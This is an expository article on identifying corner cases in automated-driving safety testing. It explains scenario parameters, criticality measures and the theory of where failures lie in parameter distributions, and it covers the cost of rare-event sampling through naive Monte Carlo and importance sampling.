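# Corner-case identification in autonomous driving: why failures cluster in the tails of parameter distributions

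## Scenario parameters, corner cases and two ways of choosing tests

In corner-case identification, engineers testing the safety of automated vehicles look for rare driving situations that a vehicle may handle badly. An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes for extended periods without a driver's commands, and it usually copes with most ordinary traffic. Testers tend to expect failures at unusual values of quantities such as distance and speed, or at unusual combinations of them. The choice of which tests to run depends a good deal on how far that expectation holds.

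Makers of driver-assistance functions used to demonstrate safety by driving many kilometres on test grounds and public roads. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, judged this too expensive for higher levels of automation and proposed deliberately varying the driving situations instead. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, place the general shift to such scenario-based testing in 2017, a year after a statistical analysis found that proving safety would take an impractical number of kilometres. A scenario is a short stretch of traffic, described as a sequence of scenes, that engineers can run in a simulator, on a test track or, with less control, on the road.

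Testers choose scenarios with the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) in mind. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) defines the ODD as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is meant to function, which may concern place, time, weather or the state of the system itself. An ODD can be narrow. The original text of *UN Regulation No 157* (UNECE, 2021), an international approval rule for automated lane-keeping systems, limited the systems to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

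The ODD also affects what counts as rare. A system restricted to traffic jams will find a truck in front of it more often than one without that restriction, and even a preference for motorway routes changes how often this happens (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*). The border of an ODD is hard to draw. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) knew of no method for defining an ODD completely, so it can be unclear whether a vehicle failed within its ODD or had already left it.

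### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of scenario description. A functional scenario describes a situation in words that experts can discuss, such as a car driving behind a truck in the right-hand lane on a bend of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as lane width, curve radius and the positions of the car and the truck, and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. Continuous ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so testers have to choose which ones to run. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a chosen scenario becomes a test case once the tester adds criteria for passing and failing.

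At the logical level, engineers can also assign a probability distribution to each range and state how the parameters depend on one another. Menzel and colleagues treat both as optional, but any question about rare events requires them, because a range alone does not show which values are rare. The operational distribution is the probability with which each concrete scenario occurs in real driving.

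Dependence between parameters matters as much as their individual distributions. In *Generating Edge Cases for Testing Autonomous Vehicles Using Real-World Data*, Karunakaran, Berrio Perez and Worrall (2023) described a lane change with seven parameters, including the manoeuvre's duration and the other car's speed at its start and end. In earlier work they had given each parameter an independent distribution, which can produce combinations of values that no real driver would. They replaced these with a joint distribution fitted to recorded lane changes.

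The term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes a concrete scenario that specifies the trajectories from one that only fixes a list of attributes. Here it means the list of values, so two runs of the same concrete scenario can unfold differently if, for example, the other driver reacts to the automated vehicle.

### A car cuts in

A cut-in with two parameters can illustrate most of the ideas. A car moves into the lane ahead of the automated vehicle, leaving a gap *g*. It travels more slowly than the automated vehicle, so the gap shrinks at closing speed *v*. The automated vehicle takes time *t* to detect the car and respond, then brakes with deceleration *a*. The other car holds its speed, and neither vehicle steers away.

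During the delay the gap shrinks by *v·t*. Braking then reduces the closing speed steadily to zero, and while it does so the gap shrinks by a further *v²/(2a)*. The vehicle avoids a crash if

*g > v·t + v²/(2a)*.

With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the requirement grows quickly:

| Closing speed | Lost during the delay | Lost while braking | Gap needed | Gap needed ÷ closing speed |
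|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 2.0 m | 1.3 m | 3.3 m | 0.83 s |
| 7 m/s | 3.5 m | 4.1 m | 7.6 m | 1.08 s |
| 10 m/s | 5.0 m | 8.3 m | 13.3 m | 1.33 s |
| 13 m/s | 6.5 m | 14.1 m | 20.6 m | 1.58 s |

Raising the closing speed from 4 to 10 m/s quadruples the necessary gap. On a chart with gap on one axis and closing speed on the other, the formula is a curve. Every cut-in on the curve or on its short-gap side ends in a crash, so these points form the failure region. A real vehicle's failure region has no such simple formula, so testers can learn its shape only by running tests.

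### Measuring how close a test came to a crash

Recording only "crash" or "no crash" loses information, because a vehicle that stops 20 cm short of a collision passes just as one that stops 20 m short does. Testers therefore use criticality measures, which measure how close a situation came to a collision. The most widely used is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. In its simplest form, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, *g/v*, which gives the time left before impact if neither road user changes speed or direction.

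Dividing the cut-in condition by *v* gives a condition on the time to collision, *g/v*, which must exceed *t + v/(2a)*. The minimum safe time to collision therefore rises with speed. A time to collision of 1 s is enough to avoid a collision at a closing speed of 4 m/s but not at 10 m/s, so ranking cut-ins by time to collision alone will put some of them in the wrong order.

Regulators have faced the same problem. UNECE's lane-keeping rule requires the system to avoid a crash when the time to collision is above a threshold calculated from the relative speed of the two vehicles. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) examined a similar European draft that takes response time and braking capability into account. For a vehicle at 100 km/h and an intruder at 5 km/h, the draft's threshold is 2.5 s, close to the 2.7 s that the cut-in formula gives with the values above. According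 to the analysis, the draft leaves out many everyday dangerous cut-ins because it starts measuring only when the intruder is 30 cm inside the lane.

Time to collision can also miss danger. It is infinite for two cars travelling 3 m apart at equal speed, because the gap is not closing, yet even light braking by the leading car could cause a crash. Time headway, the time the following car needs to reach the leader's present position, captures that danger. For crossing paths, analysts of recorded traffic often use post-encroachment time, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes as the time between one road user leaving a conflict area and another entering it. If a cyclist clears a crossing and a car enters the same spot 1 s later, the post-encroachment time is 1 s. Analysts can compute it only after both have passed.

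None of the three accounts for how bad the crash would be, though some other measures include the speed or likely severity of the impact.

### Corner cases and edge cases

In general engineering usage, an edge case has one parameter at its minimum or maximum, and a corner case has several parameters at their limits at once. If the parameter ranges are the sides of a box, the box has four corners for two parameters and 128 for the seven in the lane-change study.

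Writers on automated driving define corner cases and related terms in different ways. Karunakaran and colleagues sort concrete scenarios by frequency into typical, critical and edge cases, and define edge cases as statistical outliers that drivers rarely meet. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies, describes corner cases in one place as the highest-risk data and in another as unexpected events. Its literature search used "corner case", "edge case", "dangerous scenario" and "traffic violation" as synonyms. Zhang and colleagues prefer "critical scenario", meaning one that carries a potential risk of harm, whether or not it is rare.

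Extreme values, rarity and danger often occur together, but they don't have to. A car that cuts in 150 m ahead is at the far end of the range of gaps but poses no danger, while a vehicle with a badly tuned brake controller may fail at ordinary gaps. The distinction matters for the claim that failures cluster in the tails. If "corner case" means a rare failure, then failures in corner cases are rare by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

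Here, a corner case is a rare situation in which the system *may* fail, often a combination of parameter values that are each possible on their own. Testing is needed to determine whether it does fail. The term "edge case" appears only where a source uses it. A tail is the low-probability part of a distribution. A marginal tail contains rare values of a single parameter, and a joint tail contains rare combinations of values of several parameters.

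Testing one condition at a time can miss crashes that happen only when conditions combine, as the cut-in shows. Suppose a car cuts in 22 m ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s. On a dry road in good light, the automated vehicle needs 13.3 m to avoid a collision. If a wet road halves its braking to 3 m/s², it needs 21.7 m. If low sun doubles its delay to 1 s on a dry road, it needs 18.3 m. It avoids a collision in both cases, but with a wet road and low sun together it needs 26.7 m and crashes.

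### Three goals of a test campaign

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for systems that testers can run but whose inner workings are unknown or too complex to analyse. Finding a crash is only one of these tasks. Below, *x* is a concrete scenario, *p(x)* is its probability density in real driving and *F* is the failure region.

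- Falsification: find any *x* in *F*.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the *x* in *F* for which *p(x)* is largest.
- Failure probability estimation: compute the total probability of *F*, that is, the integral of *p(x)* over *F*.

Falsification is easy for the cut-in. A gap of 2 m at a closing speed of 20 m/s produces a crash, since the vehicle would need 43 m. The tester learns little about road safety from this crash if no driver ever cuts in that way. To find the most probable failure, the tester has to know which gaps and speeds are common. This failure often lies close to the boundary of the failure region, on the side where cut-ins are most common. The failure probability is the share of all cut-ins that end in a crash. Multiplying it by the number of cut-ins per hour gives the crash rate for cut-ins.

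The most probable failure may not come from the defect that contributes most to the failure rate. A small failure region may contain the single most probable crash, while a large region with low probability density at every point accounts for more crashes in total. An engineer with time to repair only one defect would then prevent more crashes by repairing the one behind the large region.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure probability directly, because doing so also finds failures and lets the tester identify the most likely ones. A hundred crashes found by searching for crashes do not give a failure rate, because the search method determined how often dangerous cases came up.

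### Exploitation and exploration

Each test takes simulator time or track time, so testers use the results so far to choose the next one. They can pick a test near earlier tests whose results look dangerous, which is called exploitation, or one where little or nothing has been tried, which is called exploration.

Suppose a tester has run three cut-ins, all without a crash, and uses as criticality measure the distance left between the cars at the closest point:

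| Gap | Closing speed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3 m/s | 27.8 m |
| 20 m | 5 m/s | 15.4 m |
| 12 m | 8 m/s | 2.7 m |

A tester who exploits starts from the last row and makes it slightly more dangerous, with a gap of 11 m and a closing speed of 9 m/s. The vehicle now needs 11.3 m, which is more than the gap, so it crashes. The tester has found a failure with one further test, and a few more nearby would trace the boundary of the failure region.

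A tester who explores notices instead that nobody has tried a slow cut-in at very short range, and picks a gap of 4 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s. According to the formula, the vehicle needs only 1.3 m, so it should pass the test, and usually it will. But suppose the sensors take 2 s to register a car that appears less than 5 m ahead, a defect the formula leaves out. The vehicle then needs 4.3 m and hits the other car at low speed. The exploiting tester, busy with fast cut-ins at 11 m, would have had no reason to run this test.

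Exploitation finds more failures of a kind already seen, but it can miss a separate failure region entirely. Exploration can find that region but uses many tests on situations that turn out to be safe. Neither rule, as stated, accounts for how often a situation occurs in traffic.

Most practical methods combine the two approaches. Corso and colleagues describe how a tester defines a cost function, which scores how safe each run was, and an algorithm searches for low scores. This steers the search toward dangerous runs, while adding a penalty related to coverage encourages exploration. Karunakaran and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, to choose the parameters of lane changes. The program sampled from the whole parameter space in early rounds. Later it relied on what it had learned, and the reward favoured risky cases.

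### What ISO 21448 requires

The main international standard for this kind of work is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification has a gap or the technology reaches its limits. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes on the motorway. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software error.

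The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. A developer could therefore find and fix many hazardous scenarios but barely lower the risk, if all of them were very rare.

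The SOTIF standard leaves the choice of tests to the developer. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) found that it specifies no technique for generating scenarios and no metric for judging whether a set of scenarios is good enough, though it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. They sorted 159 articles on scenario generation into five families: deriving scenarios from recorded data, optimising toward a target, combining building blocks systematically, relying on experts, and drawing at random. Data-driven methods were the most common, and random ones were very rare. They judged that no existing technique produced scenarios that met the standard's requirements.

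Putze and colleagues came to a similar view from the wording of ISO 21448. Its binding statements, those with "shall", are few and abstract, and its clauses on evaluating hazards, analysing their causes and planning tests all allow a developer to assess risk without numbers. This matters in practice because German rules accept compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025. Under that edition, a manufacturer may choose tests by exploitation, by exploration or by sampling from ordinary traffic, provided it gives a rationale for the effort behind each validation target.

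## Theory: why failures gather in the tails, and when they do not

Theory gives three reasons to expect failures in the tails of the operational distribution. Developers tend to find and repair failures at common values first. The physical margin for avoiding a crash shrinks steadily as gaps get shorter or speeds get higher, which puts the failure region at one end of each range. And under many common probability distributions, the failures that occur lie close to the most probable points of the failure region. All three reasons depend on assumptions that may not hold for a real vehicle.

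### What testing leaves behind

Suppose a fault causes failures at a constant rate *λ* per hour of use, and developers repair it the first time it shows. The probability that it survives *t* hours is *e^(−λt)*, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after *t* hours is *λe^(−λt)*. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed that this contribution can never exceed 1/(*et*), whatever the value of *λ*. Frequent faults have almost certainly gone by then, and infrequent ones add little. The worst case is a fault with *λ* = 1/*t*, as the figures for 10,000 hours of use illustrate:

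| Fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | practically none | practically none |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | one failure in 27,000 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | one failure in 1,010,000 hours |

For *N* faults the bound is *N*/(*et*). Bishop and Bloomfield compared it with test records from three versions of a nuclear reactor shutdown program, which together had 31 distinct faults. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum the bound implies.

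The derivation assumes perfect, immediate repairs and a stable pattern of use. If developers need to see a fault *d* times before they can diagnose it, the bound is *d* times higher. If the software enters a new mode of use, usage time counts from zero for every fault that only this mode can trigger. A new ODD could have the same effect on an automated vehicle, which would then fail at parameter values that are common in its new surroundings.

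A low failure rate also does not determine where in the distribution the failures lie. For a normally distributed parameter, the region more than 4.24 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 1.1 in 100,000, and so does a slice at the mean only 0.00003 standard deviations wide. Testing removes failure regions with a high total probability, and the remaining ones can be large regions in the tail or tiny ones in the middle.

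### Margins that shrink in one direction

Under the cut-in formula, a vehicle that crashes at a given gap and closing speed will also crash at any shorter gap and any higher speed. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls this property orthogonal monotonicity. When every parameter is scaled so that larger values are more dangerous, a failure region *F* has this property if, for any point *x* in *F*, every point *x′* with *x′* ≥ *x* in each coordinate is also in *F*.

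A failure region of this kind extends to the dangerous end of every parameter's range, so it cannot sit isolated in the middle of the parameter space. This is very useful to testers, because each result settles many others. A vehicle that passes at a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s would also pass every cut-in with a larger gap and a lower closing speed. That result does not settle a cut-in at 4 m and 2 m/s, where the closing speed is lower but the gap is smaller.

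However, monotonicity determines only the direction in which failures lie. A vehicle with weak brakes can fail at many everyday gaps, and failures are confined to gaps that are rare in traffic only if the vehicle is reasonably competent.

The argument also applies to every vehicle, even a perfect one. The far end of the range includes situations where no vehicle could avoid a crash, so a search that pushes parameters outward is bound to find crashes there. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous scenarios. Other vehicles were to blame for 151 of them. Failures that cluster at extreme values in such a search may result from the laws of motion or reckless traffic, and reveal little about the system under test.

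### Dominating points

The third reason depends only on probability. A distribution is light-tailed if its tail falls off at least as fast as some exponential curve, as the normal distribution's does. When the parameters are light-tailed, the probability density drops so steeply inside the failure region that nearly all failures happen just past the region's boundary, near where the boundary is closest to ordinary traffic.

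Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, give a definition for parameters that follow a joint normal distribution with mean *m* and covariance matrix *Σ*. A set *A* of points is a dominating set for *F* if every *x* in *F* has at least one *a* in *A* with

*(a − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0*,

and if no point can be left out of *A* without breaking this condition. The members of *A* are the dominating points. For independent standard normal parameters, the condition means that *x* lies on or beyond a plane through *a*, at right angles to the line from the mean to *a*. Every point beyond that plane is farther from the mean than *a* and so less probable. A dominating point is thus typically the most probable failure in its own part of the failure region. Arief and colleagues describe these points as the "corner" cases of the rare event.

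A convex failure region, one without dents or separate pieces, has a single dominating point, but other shapes can have several. In the cut-in example, the vehicle whose sensors respond late to cars less than 5 m ahead can fail in fast cut-ins at medium gaps and in slow ones at very short gaps. Each kind of failure may have its own most probable case. An estimator that uses only one dominating point can understate the failure probability without any sign of the error.

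For other light-tailed distributions, Arief and colleagues replace squared distance with a rate function *I*, which grows as a point becomes less probable. The failure probability is then roughly *e^(−I(a))*, where *a* is the most probable failure, up to a factor that changes much more slowly. This approximation is crude, and in the example that follows it gives 1.2 in 10,000, about eleven times the true value.

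### A rare combination of unremarkable values

Suppose the vehicle fails when the sum of *n* independent parameters, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at least 4.24·√*n*. The sum has standard deviation √*n*, so for any *n* the failure boundary is 4.24 standard deviations from the mean and the failure probability is about 1.1 in 100,000. The failure region is convex and has one dominating point, where by symmetry every parameter equals 4.24/√*n*.

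| Number of parameters | Value of each at the dominating point | How often a single parameter is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 1 in 59 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 1 in 13 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1 in 6 |

With two parameters, the most probable failure has both at 3 standard deviations, so it lies in the marginal tail of each and in the joint tail. With nine, each parameter is at 1.41 standard deviations, about the 92nd percentile. A driver would not notice anything unusual about any one of them. For example, the gap may be a little short, the other car a little slow and the road a little slippery. Only the combination is rare, so the failure lies in the joint tail but in no marginal tail.

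Varying one parameter at a time would miss this failure and the crash on a wet road in low sun. Raising one of the nine parameters to 3 standard deviations above its mean and leaving the rest at their means gives a sum of 3, but a failure requires 12.7.

In the example, failures also concentrate near the boundary. Half lie within 0.15 standard deviations of it, and fewer than one in a hundred lie more than one standard deviation beyond it.

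That closeness holds only in the direction away from the mean. Along the boundary, failures spread about as widely as ordinary traffic. With nine parameters, the largest value in a failure averages about 3.0, compared with 1.5 in an ordinary situation. So a typical failure contains one fairly unusual value, although no value at the dominating point is unusual. Such a value is a poor warning sign by itself, because about one ordinary situation in 75 contains one as large.

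A list of failures is not enough to confirm that failures cluster in the tails. If "unusual" means the most extreme tenth of a parameter's values, then 61% of all situations with nine independent parameters contain at least one unusual value, as do 88% of those with twenty. Finding unusual values in most failures therefore supports the claim only if such values are more common in failures than in ordinary traffic.

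Structural reliability engineers call the most probable failure the design point. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes that the region around this point often accounts for much of the failure probability, particularly when there are few parameters. This may no longer hold with very many parameters. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) draws on work by Katafygiotis and Zuev, who showed that the probability then lies in a ring far from the centre. In the example with 100 parameters, an ordinary situation lies about 10 standard deviations from the mean and a failing one about 10.9. The dominating point is much nearer the centre, at 4.24, and practically no real failure would look like it. A description of a drive at every time step can easily have hundreds of parameters, which seriously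 limits the use of dominating points as typical examples.

### Heavy tails

When tails are heavy, a single extreme value becomes the most likely cause of a failure. A heavy-tailed distribution falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large values are rare but not extremely rare. For example, a quantity might exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1.

If two such quantities add up to 20, the probability density at (19, 1) is about 146 times that at (10, 10). For two standard normal parameters that add up to 6, the even split is more likely instead, and the density at (3, 3) is about 8,100 times that at (6, 0).

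*Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2023) names the two patterns. Under the "conspiracy principle" of light-tailed systems, many small deviations combine to produce an extreme event. Under the "catastrophe principle" of heavy-tailed systems, one or a few large deviations account for nearly all of the effect. When there is exactly one, this is called the "principle of a single big jump". *Clustering of large deviations in heavy-tailed moving averages* (2026) proves a precise version of this principle for weighted sums of heavy-tailed terms. In the limit, the probability that the sum reaches an extreme set equals the probability that it does so with one term large enough by itself while all the others stay small.

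The difference determines which driving tests are worth running. On ice that allows braking of only 1 m/s², a cut-in at a closing speed of 10 m/s needs a gap of 55 m to avoid a crash, compared with 13.3 m on a dry road. An ordinary cut-in at 40 m would therefore end in a crash on ice, even though road friction is the only extreme value. If most failures were like this, testers could push one parameter at a time to its limit and leave the others at ordinary values, but if the tails are light, they have to search combinations of parameters.

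The boundary between the two patterns is less tidy than the names suggest. Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, studied two independent, non-negative quantities with the same density *f*, given that their sum is some large number *d*. What matters is how the logarithm of *f* curves far out in the tail:

- If it curves downward, the two quantities tend to contribute equally. A density proportional to *e^(−x²)* is of this type.
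- If it curves upward, one quantity tends to account for almost the whole sum, subject to a technical condition that the usual heavy-tailed densities meet.
- If it is a straight line, as for the exponential distribution, every split of the sum is equally likely.

Heavy-tailed distributions usually have the upward curve, but some light-tailed ones do too. Lehtomaa's example is a density proportional to *e^(−x−√x)*, which is light-tailed and still produces a single big jump. A density proportional to *e^(−x+√x)* has a thicker tail, yet it splits the sum evenly. Assuming either pattern is risky, because a tester would have to know the shape of the density at values that hardly any recording contains.

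### Failing inputs lie together

Research on ordinary software has found that failing inputs tend to form connected regions. This is different from the claim that failures gather in the tails of parameter distributions.

*The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) examined two programs that implement a reactor shutdown function. For each fault, Bishop plotted which inputs failed in 15 two-dimensional slices of the input space around a known failure. All 30 faults occupied contiguous regions, which he called "blob" defects, though many were angular and elongated. He acknowledged that the application was fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones found during development, so they may not resemble the faults that remain in finished software.

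Other programs show the same pattern. *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2008) cites a study by Ammann and Knight of missile-launch programs, whose failure regions were "locally continuous" at the resolution of the scan. *Randomized Quasi-Random Testing* (Liu and Chen, 2016) points out that if failing inputs lie together, passing inputs do too. This is the rationale for adaptive random testing, which spreads tests widely.

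Bishop attributes this to the intermediate quantities that programs compute from their inputs. Suppose a braking controller uses a wrong table entry whenever the required deceleration, *v²/(2g)*, is between 3 and 3.5 m/s², where *v* is the closing speed and *g* is the gap. This affects gaps from 3.6 to 4.2 m at 5 m/s, from 14.3 to 16.7 m at 10 m/s, and from 32 to 37.5 m at 15 m/s. On a chart of gap against speed, the affected inputs form a curved band that follows a line of equal required deceleration. Later steps in the program can correct the error for some of these inputs, which removes parts of the band. If the calculations before the fault are irregular, one fault can also produce several separate regions.

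Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, describe three shapes of failure region and give a short program for each:

- A block is a compact region. In the example, the program uses a wrong formula when both inputs are between 0 and 10.
- A strip is long and narrow. It arises when a condition tests for values up to 0 where it should test for values up to 1, so every input in between goes down the wrong branch.
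- A point pattern is a scatter of isolated failures, such as a program that goes wrong only when both inputs are multiples of 4.

Earlier studies met strips and blocks more often than points, according to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020).

Failures found in driving simulators also cluster. *Dynasto* (2026), which presents a method for generating driving tests, groups its failures after the search because many are minor variations of the same behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a test generator called DoppelTest, which produced 330 scenarios. Of these, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were really different. The others differed only in objects that did not affect how the vehicle drove.

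Failures can cluster without being in the tail, because clustering depends only on how close they are to one another, not on how rare their conditions are in traffic. The block in the example program would be in the middle of the distribution if inputs were usually around 5, and the faulty braking band includes both common and rare cut-ins.

Bishop therefore warned that the failure rate depends on where the pattern of use lies relative to the blob, and can change sharply if the two are close. Suppose a vehicle fails when a standard normal parameter is between 4 and 4.5, which has a probability of 2.8 in 100,000. If traffic shifts by half a standard deviation toward that region, the probability rises about sevenfold. The same shift lowers the probability of an equally wide region centred on the original mean by about a tenth.

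Contiguity strengthens the argument from repaired faults, at least for faults that depend on few parameters. A block 0.3 standard deviations wide at the centre of two parameters covers about one situation in 70, so developers would soon run into it. To survive long testing, such a block must lie where situations are rare. But if the fault requires nine parameters to fall within such a range at once, the block covers about one situation in 200 million and can stay hidden even at the centre of the distribution. One of Bishop's faults depended on only one or two inputs, and others on more, so both cases are possible.

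### Failures at ordinary values

An automated vehicle also chooses between manoeuvres, so its failures may not increase steadily with difficulty. Suppose a vehicle has to merge onto a main road and needs 4 s to get clear of an approaching car. It waits if the car is less than 50 m away and goes otherwise. The car is travelling at 15 m/s, so it covers 60 m in those 4 s. The vehicle passes the tests at 20 m and 40 m because it waits, and the test at 70 m because there is room. It crashes when the car is between 50 and 60 m away, because it pulls out without enough room.

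The failure region here is a strip in the middle of the distance range, so the vehicle fails some tests that should be easier than ones it passes. The strip stretches from 50 to 80 m at 20 m/s and disappears at speeds below 12.5 m/s. A tester who relied on monotonicity would start with the shortest distance, see a pass and conclude that all longer distances were safe.

Li and colleagues call an autopilot "rational" if passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones. They rank a test as more critical when it leaves fewer safe ways of driving. They argue that most test methods assume rationality, yet most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not satisfy both rationality and a second property, determinacy. Some failures occurred in tests that were not among the most critical, where an autopilot switched from its cautious policy to going ahead. This is fairly direct evidence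 against assuming that failures occur only in the hardest tests, although open autopilots may be less refined than commercial ones.

Determinacy means that behaviour is reproducible. If a vehicle passes a manoeuvre from one starting state, it should also pass when started from any state it went through during that manoeuvre. Without reproducible behaviour, the failure region has no sharp boundary. Each concrete scenario then has a probability of failure, which may be small but not zero at ordinary parameter values.

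Some safety models, such as the one in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), give the driving policy a fixed chance of failing each time it meets a hazard, even when the sensors have detected the hazard correctly and in time. In one set of runs, this chance was between one in a million and one in 100,000. Most of the accident risk came from policy failures after correct detection, because an accident from late detection required perception and policy to fail on the same hazard. This result depends on the assumed rates and is not a measurement, but it shows that a low failure rate at ordinary values can cause more accidents than a high rate in rare conditions, because ordinary values occur much more often.

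Whether perception errors count as tail failures depends on which parameters the tester lists. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a cut-in in front of a truck driven by commercial planning software. They kept the cut-in the same and added random errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 m plus 2% of the distance, so 2 m at 50 m. More than 2,000 random runs produced no collision, but targeted searches over the errors found some.

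On a chart of gap and closing speed, all of these collisions would fall on the same point as 2,000 safe runs. A tester who recorded only those two parameters would call them random failures at ordinary values. Warner and colleagues instead treat the whole sequence of errors as the parameter and give it a probability density, which makes the collisions rare events in the tail of the sequence's joint distribution. As with the nine parameters, a long run of moderate errors in the same direction can be very improbable even if no single error is.

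## Theory: the cost of sampling a rare failure

Knowing where failures tend to lie does not tell a tester how often they occur. The most direct way to find out is to drive in ordinary traffic and count, and Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate drives *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% at

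*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

Driving this far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would pass this test only 5% of the time, and a fleet with half their death rate would pass 22% of the time.

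Kalra and Paddock treat 275 million miles as a lower bound, because real vehicles will be involved in some fatal crashes. Measuring the rate itself takes much longer, though the distances are shorter for events that happen more often:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
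| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

All the figures are for 95% confidence. Those in the last row also give an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer when it really is.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Its author prefers to ask how much failure-free driving adds to engineers' prior confidence, since nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions. If assessors start out 90% sure that a vehicle's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and assume that it otherwise equals the human rate, they need only about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure. This reduction in mileage comes entirely from the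 initial 90%, which they have to justify with other evidence.

### Plain random sampling

A simulator replaces miles with runs, but the arithmetic stays the same. Let *P* be the failure probability. In plain random sampling, or naive Monte Carlo, a tester draws *n* concrete scenarios from the operational distribution, runs them and divides the number of failures by *n*. Each run counts as 1 with probability *P* and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is *P*(1 − *P*). The standard error of the average is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*). Dividing this by *P* gives the relative error:

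√((1 − *P*)/(*nP*)) ≈ 1/√(*nP*).

The expected number of failures is *nP*, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles follows from the same rule. A fleet with the human death rate would have 96 deaths over that distance, which is enough to estimate the rate to within 20% (1.96/√96) at 95% confidence.

In the earlier example with a failure boundary 4.24 standard deviations from the mean, *P* was 1.1 in 100,000. Estimating *P* with a relative error of 10% takes about 9 million runs. At a minute per run, one computer would need 17 years. Nine times out of ten, a tester who stops after 10,000 runs will see no failures.

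### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test than in traffic, then corrects for the difference. Suppose one drive in 1,000 takes place on ice, but the tester puts ice in half the test runs. Ice is then 500 times more common in the test than in traffic, so each crash on ice should count as 1/500 of a crash.

In general, the tester draws scenarios from a density *q(x)* instead of the real density *p(x)*. Each failure gets the weight *w(x)* = *p(x)/q(x)*, known as the likelihood ratio. Let *h(x)* be 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario *x* and 0 if it does not. The estimate is the average of *h(x)·w(x)* over all runs. It is unbiased, which means that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole campaign, because *q* cancels:

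∫ *h(x)·w(x)·q(x)* d*x* = ∫ *h(x)·p(x)* d*x* = *P*.

The only condition on *q* is that it be positive wherever failures can occur. The correction also relies on *p(x)*, so any error in the fitted distribution carries over into the estimate.
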